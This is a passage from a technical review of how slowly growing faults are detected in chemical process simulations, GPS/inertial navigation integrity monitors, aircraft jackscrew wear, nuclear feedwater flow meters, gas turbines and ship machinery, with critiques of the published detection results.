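In 2018, Du and Du shortened the detection delays with the method in *Fault Detection using Empirical Mode Decomposition based PCA and CUSUM*. It splits each signal into fast and slow components, reduces the weight of those that look normal, and then applies a cumulative sum to the variable most sensitive to the fault. In their simulations, the delays fell from 115 to 3.9 hours for fault 3, from 142 to 32.7 for fault 9 and from 65 to 30.3 for fault 15. They assumed that measurement noise was small, and they too chose the variable for a fault they already knew.

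### What the detection rates above 96% required

Gao and colleagues removed the need to choose a variable for each fault. Their method collects seven simple detection statistics over a sliding window of 150 samples and summarises how they vary. It then compresses the result with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce healthy data from a shorter code. A second layer repeats the process, and the alarm depends on how far the final features are from their healthy values.

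With the long windows, which were essential, this flagged 97.55% of the faulty samples for faults 3 and 9 and 96.05% for fault 15, with false alarms on 0.95% of healthy samples.

| Window layers | Fault 3 | Fault 9 | Fault 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.55% | 8.35% | 1.55% |
| One | 98.60% | 98.70% | 80.05% |
| Two | 97.55% | 97.55% | 96.05% |

With readings every three minutes, each window covers 7.5 hours, and the two layers together use about 15 hours of data. The training data covered 200 hours of healthy operation, which gives plenty of readings but only about 13 separate 15-hour stretches. That is little evidence of how much such stretches vary in a healthy plant. On fault 13, a slow drift, the method flagged 97.4% of samples, no better than plain PCA.

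Miraliakbar, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *Online Fault Detection and Classification of Chemical Process Systems*, used a cumulative sum that doesn't assume Gaussian data and reached similar rates of 97.08% for fault 3, 96.30% for fault 9 and 95.99% for fault 15. Their delays were much shorter, at 202, 251 and 263 steps of about ten seconds each, or 35 to 45 minutes.

But they allowed one false alarm every 500 steps, or about every 86 minutes. If false alarms came at random, roughly two in five healthy runs would raise one within 250 steps, so an operator who acted on the first alarm would often be responding to noise. The method did detect a real change, though, because its statistic kept rising after the alarm, and in one run with fault 3 it averaged about four times the threshold.

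Average detection delays can be misleading, as the weaker methods in the same study show. PCA flagged only 2% of samples for fault 9 and 1% for fault 15, with average delays of 268 and 285 steps. These detections were probably chance, because PCA's false-alarm rate implies one false alarm about every 278 steps.

Detection rates also depend on how long the experiment runs after the fault. Miraliakbar and colleagues ran theirs for 7,000 steps, so a method that starts its alarm after 202 steps and keeps it on has a detection rate of 97.1%. If the experiment ran for only 1,050 steps, about three hours, the same method would have a rate of 81%.

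The table lists the delays. Those for the 2024 method assume that all missed samples came before the first alarm. Fault sizes, sampling rates and false-alarm limits differ between the studies, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Fault 3 | Fault 9 | Fault 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cumulative sums, 2010 | 127 h | 8.2 h | 41 h |
| Combined chart, 2010 | 102 h | 276 h | 90 h |
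| Filtered cumulative sum, 2018 | 3.9 h | 32.7 h | 30.3 h |
| Feature ensemble, 2024 | about 2.5 h | about 2.5 h | about 4 h |
| Distribution-free cumulative sum, 2025 | 0.6 h | 0.7 h | 0.75 h |

Newer methods don't always do better. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network that learns connections between sensors. Its score is the probability that it rates a faulty window as more abnormal than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The network scored 0.500 on fault 3, 0.537 on fault 9 and 0.519 on fault 15, but 0.918 on fault 13, which is a slow drift.

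Their data preparation may explain part of this. They subtract each window's own average, in effect a very short rolling baseline, which removes a constant offset once the fault fills the 2.5-hour window. It removes less of a drift, which keeps changing inside the window. The network also scored only 0.515 for fault 4, a step change that PCA detected almost perfectly in Gao and colleagues' tests.

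### Making the faults smaller

In *Novel multivariate q-sigma rule focusing on process variation for incipient fault detection*, Chen and Luo (2020) reduced 13 Tennessee Eastman faults to a tenth of their usual size. They set every threshold high enough to give no false alarms on their healthy data. With these thresholds, Pilario and Cao's index missed faults 3 and 9 but detected the slow drift of fault 13 after 8.5 hours.

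Chen and Luo's rule raises an alarm when six successive values of one residual lie beyond a limit on the same side. With the limit at 0.82 standard deviations, it detected faults 3, 4, 5, 9, 12 and 13, each after exactly 2.15 hours. Six different faults are unlikely to become detectable at the same moment. More likely, the simulations shared the same random noise and the rule responded to it.

The reported false-alarm rate of zero doesn't rule this out, because Chen and Luo lowered the limit as far as they could without causing an alarm in the healthy data. If the 15 residuals they monitored were independent Gaussian noise, six values in a row beyond 0.82 would occur almost twice in a 960-sample run.

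*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) also used weakened versions of faults 3, 4 and 9, and put each fault in only one of ten copies of the plant. PCA detected none of the faults, but methods that allow for curved relations between variables detected them. Feedback control can create such relations, so a better model of healthy behaviour may reveal a fault that a linear model misses. However, the charts gave a false alarm about every 20 observations, which is far too often for a monitor that has to run for months.

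### Ageing in hours and plants that never change

Simulated faults develop much faster than most real ones. In Pilario and Cao's reactor, fouling halves the heat transfer in 11.5 hours, and the alarm comes after 1.6 hours, at a 9% loss. Their index uses only ten minutes of data at a time, so it can't gather weak evidence over weeks. If the halving took six months and the alarm still needed a 9% loss, it would come after about 25 days. The decline is also assumed to be smooth and exponential, but a real exchanger may foul unevenly or recover after cleaning.

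Knowing the faults in advance can influence a method's design even when its training data contain no faults. Bin Shams and colleagues chose variables to suit the faults they were testing, as did Du and Du. Gao and colleagues used two window layers for most versions of their method and three for another, and the best number depends on the fault. Engineers can't make these choices from test results when the fault has never occurred.

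The labels can also cause scoring errors. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, show a run with every sample labeled faulty, although the pressure first drops sharply around sample 170. A method that correctly treats the early samples as healthy would be penalized.

The most important difference from a real plant is probably that a healthy simulated plant stays the same. Miraliakbar and colleagues set their threshold using 9,600 healthy runs, equivalent to more than four years of operation. The threshold gave almost the same false-alarm rate on new runs because they came from the same simulator with the same settings. Over four years, a real plant would go through seasons, repairs and changes of raw material. In their main study, Hartung and colleagues therefore test detection methods on measurements from a pilot-scale distillation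 plant.

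## Slowly growing errors in satellite and inertial navigation

The standard slow fault in aircraft navigation is a ramp, an error that grows steadily. If a satellite's clock starts to drift, for example, the distance that a receiver measures to that satellite becomes a little more wrong every second. Bhatti, Ochieng and Feng (2006), in *Integrity of an integrated GPS/INS system*, sorted the faults of combined satellite and inertial navigation into six classes and judged slow ramps the worst case for detection. Engineers have therefore tested monitors on ramps with known growth rates. Aviation usually allows at most one false alarm per 100,000 hours, a far stricter limit than in the chemical-plant studies.

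Satellite faults are rare, but they can occur without anyone's interference. In *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2023*, Stein, Finn and colleagues (2025) found that GPS met every performance standard they examined for that year except the one for the probability of a satellite fault. One satellite had integrity faults on 25 January and 10 July.

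### Why the filter follows a slow range error

A GPS receiver measures its distance, or range, to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. The ranges are noisy but stay accurate over long periods. An inertial system uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to work out how far an aircraft has moved from a known starting point. Its output is smooth, but its errors build up with time. A Kalman filter uses the ranges to correct the slowly growing errors in the inertial system.

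In a tightly coupled system, the filter works with individual ranges instead of a finished GPS position. It predicts each range from the inertial position and the satellite's known orbit, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. Navigation engineers call this residual the innovation:

r = z − H·x⁻

Here z is the measurement, x⁻ is the filter's estimate before it uses z, and H converts that estimate into a predicted measurement. The filter then adds K·r to x⁻, where K is its gain.

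The filter's estimate includes the errors in inertial position and velocity, which the filter models as drifting. In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin calculated how long an airliner that had lost GPS could fly straight on inertial sensors alone and stay within one nautical mile of its estimated position, with 95% probability. With gyroscopes accurate to 0.01 degrees per hour, the time is 95 minutes, which corresponds to an average error growth of about 0.3 metres per second. With gyroscopes accurate to 1 degree per hour, the time is 8.5 minutes and the growth about 3.6 metres per second.

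A range error that grows by 0.1 metres per second therefore grows more slowly than the drift the filter is meant to correct. The filter can treat much of the range error as inertial error and move the estimated position to match. As with the simple bias estimator, the innovation then depends mainly on how fast the error is growing.

### Averaging innovations or leaving out a satellite

Lee and O'Laughlin did their study at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, for a group writing standards for these systems. The group broadly agreed that ramps of 0.1 to 2 metres per second were the worst case, but disagreed on whether a monitor could detect them with the required probability of 0.999 when the receiver had no spare satellites. The study compared two methods, each with a false-alarm limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

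A Litton system certified for Airbus aircraft already used innovation averaging. It tests the innovations from the latest 2.5-minute cycle and their averages over 10 and 30 minutes. Averaging the 12 cycles in half an hour shrinks independent noise by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. An innovation that stays at 1.5 standard deviations is easy to miss in one cycle, but its average over 12 cycles is more than five standard deviations from zero.

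Solution separation, which Honeywell proposed in 1995, runs one filter on all the satellites and several others that each leave out one satellite. If a satellite develops a fault, the filter that leaves it out never receives the bad ranges, so they can't bias its position estimate. The monitor raises an alarm when the horizontal distance between that estimate and the one from the all-satellite filter exceeds a threshold.

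The simulated aircraft flew for an hour with a full set of satellites. Lee and O'Laughlin then switched off two satellites and added a steadily growing range error to a third. This typically left four healthy satellites in view. Both methods took about the same time to detect the error, and both always identified the faulty satellite. The range error at detection is its growth rate multiplied by the detection delay.

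| Growth of range error | Delay, both methods | Range error at detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | about 25 min | about 150 m |
| 0.5 m/s | about 10 min | about 300 m |
| 2 m/s | about 5 min | about 600 m |

The slower errors took longer to detect but were smaller when detected. Making the ramp 20 times slower increased the delay about fivefold, somewhat less than the sevenfold increase expected from the cube-root formula, and cut the range error at detection to a quarter. Innovation averaging detected the slowest ramp only with its 10- and 30-minute windows. The 2.5-minute average didn't cross its threshold.

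These delays come from runs without random measurement noise, so they show how the filter responds to the ramp but not how much the delay varies from flight to flight. The study also dates from 1999, when the United States still deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and its filter allowed for 15 metres of noise in each 2.5-minute range measurement. The degradation ended in 2000, so a modern receiver should be able to use tighter thresholds.

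### When too few healthy satellites remain

In a harder test, Lee and O'Laughlin switched off three satellites. For most of the next hour, this left the faulty satellite and only three healthy ones, one fewer than a receiver needs to calculate its position and the error of its own clock. Ten minutes after the switch-off, the faulty satellite's range error began growing by 0.5 metres per second. Solution separation took 32.5 minutes to detect the fault, by which time the error had reached 975 metres. Innovation averaging took 40 minutes, by which time it had reached 1,200 metres, compared with about 300 metres in the easier case.

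The healthy ranges alone could no longer fix the aircraft's position, so the monitor also had to rely on the inertial system, and a slow range error closely resembles inertial drift. Timing also mattered. Both methods detected a faster ramp, of 1 metre per second, when it began ten minutes before the satellites disappeared, and they did so while the healthy ranges were still available.

Lee and O'Laughlin thought a ramp slower than about 0.1 metres per second might escape timely detection if the shortage of satellites lasted an hour. They considered such a long shortage unlikely unless many satellites had failed. A very slow error also gives GPS ground controllers more time to notice it before it becomes dangerous.

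### What a guaranteed bound costs

Aviation monitors also calculate a protection level, a limit that the position error should not exceed without an alarm. In solution separation, the monitor raises an alarm if the full solution and the solution without the faulty satellite are more than a distance D apart. The solution without the faulty satellite is within some distance A of the true position with probability 0.999. When it is, and there is no alarm, the full solution is within D + A of the true position. Any satellite might be faulty, so the monitor calculates D + A for each one and uses the largest value.

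This argument doesn't depend on how fast the fault grows, so the bound holds for slow and sudden faults alike. But the argument does assume that only one satellite is faulty and that the filter's model of ordinary errors is correct.

However, A becomes very large when the remaining satellites are few or badly placed. For a non-precision approach, in which the aircraft descends towards a runway without vertical guidance, the protection level had to stay below 555 metres. In the test at 0.1 metres per second, solution separation removed the faulty satellite, but its protection level then grew to 1,700 metres, which would have made the approach unavailable for almost 45 minutes. With innovation averaging, the protection level peaked at just over 400 metres. Even without a fault, the protection level exceeded 550 metres with solution separation during a satellite shortage, but never exceeded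 250 metres with innovation averaging.

The smaller limits from innovation averaging have no comparable proof. The method's formula combines several quantities that should make the limit large enough, but only simulation can test whether they do. Litton reported that extensive simulations had confirmed the method's performance, but Lee and O'Laughlin couldn't run enough cases to check. Showing a detection probability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a miss for each kind of fault in each situation.

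The formula included the observed separation between solutions, which grows with the fault. Bhatti and colleagues explain in their 2006 review why a later version dropped it. It bounded the error with a probability of only 0.999, which was too weak for the overall safety requirement. It also changed with each measurement, so an acceptable protection level at one moment gave little assurance about the next few minutes.

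### Monitoring how fast the test statistic grows

In the 2007 doctoral thesis *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, Bhatti judged the existing methods inadequate for slowly growing errors because they took too long to detect them. Bhatti proposed a rate detector, which estimates how fast the innovation-averaging statistic is rising and triggers an alarm if the rate is too high, even if the statistic is still below its own threshold. In simulation, the detector cut the detection time for the worst slow error by about 40%. Bhatti recommended running it alongside the existing methods.

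The first version of the rate detector did not work well on real data. Bhatti, Ochieng and Feng (2011), in *Performance of rate detector algorithms for an integrated GPS/INS system*, used recordings from a van driven around Nottingham with a GPS receiver and a high-quality inertial unit. The test statistic contained a residual bias that had been close to zero in the simulations. The rate detector is a small Kalman filter, so they added the bias to the quantities it estimates.

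They then added an artificial error to one satellite's range that grew by 0.1 metres per second. Innovation averaging detected it after 320 seconds, when the error had reached 32 metres. Solution separation detected it after 250 seconds, at 25 metres, and the revised rate detector after 40 seconds, at 4 metres.

Even the two older methods were far quicker than in the MITRE simulation, where an error growing at the same rate took about 25 minutes to detect. The van had between six and nine satellites in view, and the deliberate degradation of GPS had ended. Its filter also used four sets of ranges per second, instead of one averaged set every 2.5 minutes. Because satellites, noise and sampling all differed, we can't tell from these two results how much each contributed to the faster detection.

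The 40-second result is impressive, but it comes from one recording and one injected error per method. It is weak evidence about false alarms, a particular concern for a detector that responds to small changes in a test statistic. The detector also needed eight minutes to settle before it could start detecting errors.

The advantage also may not extend to much slower errors. If the innovation levels off under a ramp, as the bias estimator's residual does, the detector has to respond before the rise ends, and a slower ramp produces a smaller rise. The added bias estimate could also absorb some of that rise.

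### The limits of a longer memory

Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, studied a monitor that squares each innovation, divides it by its expected variance and adds up the results from the start of the flight. They found that collecting evidence over the whole flight, which can help reveal slow errors, also makes the monitor very sensitive to small mistakes in its noise model.

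Suppose the filter receives eight ranges per second and assumes a noise variance that is 4% too low. Each scaled square is then about 4% too large on average. At first, random variation in the total hides this excess. But the excess grows in proportion to time, while the random variation grows only with the square root of time. If the threshold is set for a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, a healthy system's total has about a 40% chance of being above it after half an hour. If the assumed variance is instead 4% too high, false alarms almost disappear, but a fault has to be larger to cause an alarm.

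Quartararo and Langel therefore used 60 sums covering different periods, from the last ten seconds to the last ten minutes, and also tested the newest innovations. They simulated an aircraft whose satellite ranges all began to drift after 20 minutes in a way that was consistent with a false vertical position. The position error grew with the square of time. Because the ranges still agreed with one another, only the inertial sensors could reveal the fault.

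The table shows results for an aviation-grade inertial unit, with 100 runs for each fault. Each percentage is the highest detection rate a monitor reached at any moment. The last column gives the position error when the set of 60 sums first reached a detection rate of 99%.

| Position error ten minutes after onset | Newest innovations only | Sum since start of flight | Set of 60 sums | Position error at 99% detection |
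|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 2% | 8% | 8% | not reached |
| 500 m | 2% | 8% | 100% | 23 m |
| 750 m | 19% | 48% | 100% | 8 m |
| 1,000 m | 84% | 100% | 100% | 5 m |
| 1,250 m | 99% | 100% | 100% | 3 m |

Here the slower faults had grown larger by the time they were detected, the opposite of the MITRE result. The slowest one moved the estimated position by 250 metres in ten minutes, and even the best monitor rarely detected it.

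The difference probably comes from which measurements remained independent of the fault. In the main MITRE tests, four healthy satellites still gave an accurate position, so a slow error on the fifth became steadily harder to reconcile with the other ranges. In Quartararo and Langel's simulations, every range contained the fault, and the filter used those ranges to correct the inertial sensors. With a cheaper inertial unit, the calculated probability of detection for two of the faults rose for about 100 seconds and then fell, because the filter had begun to follow the false position. The simulations kept using the faulty ranges even after an alarm, whereas a working system would try to remove them.

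A better inertial unit helps because the filter attributes less of a discrepancy to inertial drift. With the cheaper unit, the set of 60 sums detected only 1% of the 1,000-metre faults and reached 100% only when the fault was 1,500 metres.

### Bounding an error that never triggers an alarm

If some slow errors will always escape detection, a navigation system can make its protection level large enough to contain them. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cars. The system jointly estimates the vehicle's motion over the last 15 seconds, instead of updating only the latest position, and calculates the protection level with a form of solution separation.

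In recordings from a 21.8-kilometre drive in Hong Kong, researchers added an error to one satellite's range that grew by 2 metres per second, up to 80 metres. The separation for that satellite reached only 73% of its alarm threshold. A different check withdrew the protection level for one second, but the system otherwise continued to treat it as valid, and the position error stayed within it throughout. The protection level calculation always allows for a separation as large as the threshold, so it already covers a fault that stays just below the threshold.

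Even without an injected fault, the same drive contained a slow error. The estimated position was on average 7.2 metres too far north and 2.7 metres too far east, and the variation in this offset was much smaller than the offset itself. Hu and colleagues suggest that slowly changing range errors caused it, such as signal delays in the upper atmosphere that the standard correction doesn't remove. The filter was designed for range errors that average zero and are independent from one moment to the next, so its uncertainty estimate was much too small. About 79% of the horizontal errors were more than three times the filter's standard deviation, compared with 0.27% for the Gaussian reference.

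At one point, a protection level based only on the filter's uncertainty was 9.97 metres, while the measured error was 10.00 metres. The reference position was not accurate enough to prove that the error exceeded the protection level, but there was clearly no margin. The full method also allows for undetected satellite faults and a constant error of up to 2 metres in every range measurement, which raised the protection level at that moment to 10.43 metres.

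The larger protection levels made the system available less often. With an alert limit of 15 metres, horizontal availability on this drive fell from 93% to 88%. On a second drive among tall buildings, the full method was available only 21% of the time.

The method is also less sensitive to persistent faults. To test a satellite, it removes only that satellite's newest range. If the fault began several seconds earlier, older faulty ranges remain in the 15-second window or in the summary of earlier data. The solution meant to exclude the satellite then still contains part of its error, so the separation is too small. The separate filters in the MITRE study avoided this because each excluded one satellite from the start. Hu and colleagues propose removing all of a satellite's ranges in the window and adding a limit for any error remaining from earlier data.

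Slow errors also make the protection levels hard to validate. On the first drive, none of the 1,310 valid horizontal protection levels was smaller than the measured error. But the errors changed so slowly that these readings were equivalent to only about 24 independent ones. Twenty-four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 12%, far above the system's safety target of one in ten million.

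## Wear, fouling and sensor drift in machines in service

Except in experiments where researchers inject the errors, engineers usually learn of a slow fault from an inspection, a loss of output or an accident, and then try to work out how long it had been growing.

### The jackscrew of Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. On the MD-83, a long screw called a jackscrew turns inside a nut to set the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that keeps the nose level. The nut's threads had worn so thin that the jackscrew tore them out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. The Federal Aviation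 Administration (FAA) account, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads.

A monitor that compared the pilots' commands with the stabilizer's movement would probably have shown nothing unusual for years, because each turn of the screw moves the stabilizer by the same amount however thin the threads have worn. In *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB concluded that the system worked normally at the start of the last flight and jammed during the climb. The pilots later switched on the autopilot, which moved other control surfaces to compensate and so hid how far out of balance the aircraft was.

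Mechanics therefore had to measure the wear directly. With the aircraft on the ground, they used a special tool to pull the stabilizer down, which reversed the load on the screw. They then used a dial gauge to measure how far the screw moved inside the nut. This movement, called end play, is 0.003 to 0.010 inches in a new assembly. The manufacturer allowed up to 0.040 inches and expected wear of about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours.

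On 27 September 1997, when the aircraft had flown 17,699 hours, a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inches and planned a replacement. Three days later, a different mechanic repeated the test five times and got 0.033 inches each time, and the aircraft returned to service. The airline's next check was due 30 months later, after about 9,550 more flight hours, but the aircraft crashed after 28 months and nearly 9,000 hours.

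The table compares the expected wear with the errors in measuring it.

| Quantity | Inches |
|---|---|
| Expected wear between two checks | 0.010 |
| Difference between the two readings in September 1997 | 0.007 |
| Room below the limit after the second reading | 0.007 |
| Largest shortfall with tools the airline made itself | 0.005 |
| Largest measurement error in the NTSB's study | 0.030 |

The measurement error could be three times the wear the check was supposed to reveal. The two readings differed by the equivalent of 7,000 hours of expected wear. Even if the lower reading was correct and the nut wore at the expected rate, it would have passed the limit about 2,500 hours before the next check.

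Both readings also suggested that the nut was already wearing too fast. If the end play was 0.007 inches when the assembly was new, the average wear had been between 0.0015 and 0.0019 inches per 1,000 hours. The mechanic who took part in the first check later said that he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old. But the work card required only a check that the end play was within limits. Until July 2000, airlines didn't have to record a reading that passed, so they might not have the earlier values needed to detect an unusual rate of wear.

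After the accident, the FAA required airlines to check end play every 2,000 flight hours and report the results. The NTSB analysed 3,174 measurements from 1,493 aircraft. Expected wear between checks was 0.002 inches, so successive readings from the same aircraft should have agreed closely. But the correlation was 0.553 between the first and second readings and 0.416 between the second and third. If each reading is the true end play plus an independent error, these correlations imply that errors caused about 45% of the variation among readings in the first case and 58% in the second.

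Even a fairly good gauge would give a low correlation if nearly all the nuts had similar wear, but there was other evidence of large measurement errors. On one Alaska Airlines aircraft, the end play measured about 0.052 inches with one amount of torque on the tool and 0.082 inches with slightly less. In 2002, mechanics measured only 0.001 inches on two aircraft, which is less than the end play of a new assembly. Investigators concluded that the mechanics had turned the tool the wrong way.

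By the time of the crash, the nut had lost about 90% of its thread thickness. Given the thread dimensions in the NTSB report, this loss implies that the nut wore at roughly ten times the expected rate, on average, after the 1997 check. The airline had no later measurement that could reveal that the wear had sped up.

### Flow meters with opposite errors

Operators of a nuclear plant have to keep the reactor's heat output below a licensed limit. They calculate the output mainly from the water that flows into the steam generators:

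P ≈ q·(h_s − h_w)

Here q is the mass of water flowing per second, and h_s and h_w are the heat contents of a kilogram of steam and of feedwater. The French utility EDF examined errors in this calculation for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation. Their report, *Plant Support Engineering* (2007), attributes at least 80% of the uncertainty in calculated power at pressurized-water reactors to the flow measurement.

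Many plants measure flow from the pressure drop across a narrow section of pipe. Flow is proportional to the square root of the pressure drop, so deposits that increase the pressure drop by 4% make the measured flow about 2% too high. Magnetite, an iron oxide, can build up on the meter and cause this kind of error, but whether the reading is too high or too low depends on the meter's shape.

| Meter | Effect of deposits on the pressure drop | Indicated flow | Typical error |
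|---|---|---|---|
| Venturi, a smoothly narrowing tube | Larger | Too high | About 2% at US plants, up to 2.5% at French plants |
| Orifice plate, a plate with a sharp-edged hole | Smaller | Too low | Up to 1% by the end of an operating cycle |

If a venturi reads too high, the plant produces less power than its licence allows. A 1% error costs a 1,200-megawatt unit nearly $3.5 million a year at an electricity price of $35 per megawatt-hour. If an orifice plate reads too low, the reactor runs above its calculated power, which reduces the safety margin. An error that reaches 1% over a cycle of a year or more grows by less than 0.1% per month.

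The operators' adjustments keep the error from showing in the flow and power readings. They hold calculated power at its limit, so when a venturi starts to read 1% high, they reduce the real flow by about 1% and the indicated flow stays the same. The furnace with the drifting thermocouple had the same problem. In one of EPRI's examples, power and feedwater flow looked constant, but the error showed up as a trend in turbine inlet pressure, which, like control effort, nobody was holding constant.

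Engineers at the Ginna plant in New York State found fouling in a similar way in the early 1980s. According to *Acoustic flow measurement optimizes power output at Rochester Gas and Electric*, their trend analysis showed a small but significant loss of output a few months into each operating cycle. After calculating the heat flows through the plant and testing the main unit, they suspected that both feedwater venturis were fouled.

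Unit 3 of Sweden's Ringhals plant provides more direct evidence. In *Venturi Fouling and What Can Cause an Overestimate of the Flow Rate*, Hedberg and Nilsson explain that adding hydrazine to the feedwater reduces the magnetite deposits and brings the meter's reading closer to its original calibration, but the deposits then grow back. This makes fouling a much more convincing explanation than a trend alone would, although Hedberg and Nilsson were still looking for the exact mechanism behind an error of about 1%.

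### When the correcting instrument is wrong

Many American plants tried to recover the lost output with ultrasonic flow meters, which have no narrow section to foul. Operators can correct a venturi's reading by multiplying it by the ratio of ultrasonic to venturi flow. If the ultrasonic meter shows 3,990 units and the venturi 4,040, the correction factor is 0.988. Calculated power then falls by 1.2%, and the operators raise the reactor's output back to the limit.

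Any error in the ultrasonic meter therefore becomes an error in reactor power. Between 2000 and 2003, an industry body documented 14 cases in which American plants exceeded their power limits. One plant ran at 102.7% of its permitted power for 15 months. EPRI says these events happened largely because suppliers and operators poorly understood the new meters. Staff had relied too much on the suppliers and hadn't rigorously compared reactor power with other plant measurements.

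The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had reviewed the ultrasonic meters for approved increases in power. But according to *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*, its staff had not specifically reviewed their use to recover output lost through venturi degradation. When NRC staff reassessed Crossflow, one of the main ultrasonic systems, they found its calibration based on laboratory tests unacceptable.

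These ultrasonic errors may not have developed slowly. A calibration can be wrong from the day of installation, with an error that stays constant. It can still escape attention if staff expect the correction to increase output, because the increase looks like a successful repair.

### Sensors that drift together

Plants often have several sensors for the same quantity, so engineers can compare each one with the average. If one of four identical sensors drifts by d, the average moves by d/4 and the faulty sensor differs from it by 3d/4. But if all four drift by d, the average also moves by d and the differences remain zero, so the comparison can't detect an error that all the sensors share.

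Sensors of the same type, age and operating conditions are likely to share errors. Ginna's two venturis are an example, because the same water could leave deposits on both. The French plants have a venturi and an orifice plate in the same system, and deposits shift their readings in opposite directions. If the venturi read 2.5% high and the orifice plate 1% low, they would differ by 3.5%. Comparing different kinds of meter can therefore reveal fouling that comparing identical ones would miss.

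A method from the River Bend plant in Louisiana takes this further. It uses 16 measurements that depend on reactor power, such as turbine pressures, feedwater temperature and steam flow. Engineers average each measurement over two hours of steady operation at full power. For most of them, they then calculate

P_i = P_ref · x_i/x_ref

where x_i is the present value and x_ref is the value at a known power P_ref. Temperatures need a slightly different formula because they aren't zero when power is zero. The final estimate is a weighted average of the 16 results, with each weight proportional to 1 divided by the square of that measurement's uncertainty.

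If each result has an uncertainty of 2% and the errors are independent, the average has an uncertainty of 0.5%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the uncertainty is about 1.1%, and adding more measurements with the same correlation cannot reduce it below 1%. The method also assumes that the reference values came from a period without drift. If the meters were already fouled then, that fouling becomes part of the baseline.

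EPRI's survey shows that fouling is only one of several causes of drift in calculated power. Of the 19 plants that replied, 14 had experienced such drift. Three reported venturi fouling, one reported drift in a pressure transmitter, and one reported an offset in a transmitter's power supply. Other causes included an eroded venturi and faulty temperature sensors. Plants with past problems may have been more likely to reply, so the survey doesn't show how common drift is across nuclear plants.

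### Fouled compressors in gas turbines

Particles that pass through a gas turbine's air filters stick to its compressor blades. This fouling roughens the blades, so they move less air and compress it less efficiently, and the turbine produces less power. *Gas Turbine Deterioration and Recovery*, which examines six General Electric LM2500 gas turbines on a North Sea installation, describes compressor fouling as the main reported reason for lost performance. But it also notes that monitoring systems can have difficulty separating fouling from the effects of weather, load and other deterioration.

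Turbomachinery Magazine's *Quantifying the proven benefits of water washing of gas turbines* describes a study in which blade roughness of 102 microns reduced power by 8.7%. It treats this as typical of about 12 months of fouling, or an average loss of 0.7% per month.

Weather can easily hide a change of this size. Gas turbines produce less power in warm air because it is less dense. If a turbine loses 0.7% of its power for every extra degree Celsius, an error of 1 °C in the measured air temperature would look like a month of fouling. If that error came from drift in the temperature sensor, averaging more power readings wouldn't remove it.

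Fouling in a turbine often builds up fastest in about the first thousand operating hours and then levels off. A monitor with a rolling baseline may have its best chance of detecting the fouling during this period. Once the deposits stop growing, the baseline catches up and the residual returns to zero, even though the turbine still produces less power.

Operators can also measure compressor fouling by comparing the turbine's power shortly before and after a wash, when most other conditions are similar. The slow loss then appears as a sudden gain at a known time, which is much easier to detect. Hydrazine made the same comparison possible at Ringhals. Washing can also separate fouling from permanent wear, even when the two look nearly the same in ordinary operation.

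But the gain after washing measures only the recovered part of the loss. In the study that Turbomachinery Magazine describes, washing restored at most half of the lost power. An engineer who treated the recovered power as the whole effect of fouling would underestimate that effect by at least half and attribute the rest to wear.

### Monitoring ships without known faults

Recent studies of ships use real operating data, but the data contain few real faults. Tveten and Stakkeland simulated overheating because known faults in the 45 propulsion motors they studied were too rare to train a system to recognize them.

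They also cite an earlier analysis of a real fault, which found that a cumulative-sum test on the difference between measured and predicted temperatures could have detected the fault two hours before the motor shut down. This is useful evidence that the approach can work outside a simulation, but it is one case, analysed afterwards. The fault also developed over hours, so it is weak evidence that the test would detect one that develops over months. The motors are also so large that a local hot spot can develop away from the installed sensors.

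Mendoza, Puertas and colleagues studied two diesel generators on a Colombian Navy training ship in *Development of a Residual-Based Anomaly Detection System with Persistence Logic* (2026). Their data were much less detailed. The crew wrote down temperatures, pressures and electrical load by hand every hour, and someone later copied the log sheets into spreadsheets.

One method predicts temperatures under normal operation and smooths the residuals with a weighted average. It reports a fault only when the smoothed residual stays outside its limits for long enough. This persistence rule can prevent a copying error or a brief change in load from causing an alarm. When a fault develops over weeks, the few extra hours needed to report it hardly matter.

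However, the rule gives less protection than it might seem to, because successive smoothed values are correlated. If each value had an independent 1% chance of crossing the limit, the chance of three crossings in a row would be one in a million. But if the average gives the newest reading a weight of 0.2, each smoothed value has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one, so one unusual reading can push several values in a row over the limit.

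The ship's fault records were sparse, and their dates didn't reliably match the measurements. Mendoza and colleagues therefore tested the method on simulated faults, which it detected at several levels of severity. Their healthy data came from the same ship, so the baseline could include slow wear that the crew had never noticed.

Such monitoring is still unusual at sea. According to a figure cited by Mendoza and colleagues, only 2% of classed ships, those that a classification society certifies, schedule maintenance based on the measured condition of their equipment. Other ships rely mainly on fixed schedules and repairs after something goes wrong.

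### Scheduled tests for hidden faults

Some faults produce no usable signal during normal operation. A safety valve that has stuck shut looks the same as a working one until the pressure rises. Engineers find such faults by testing the equipment at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong.

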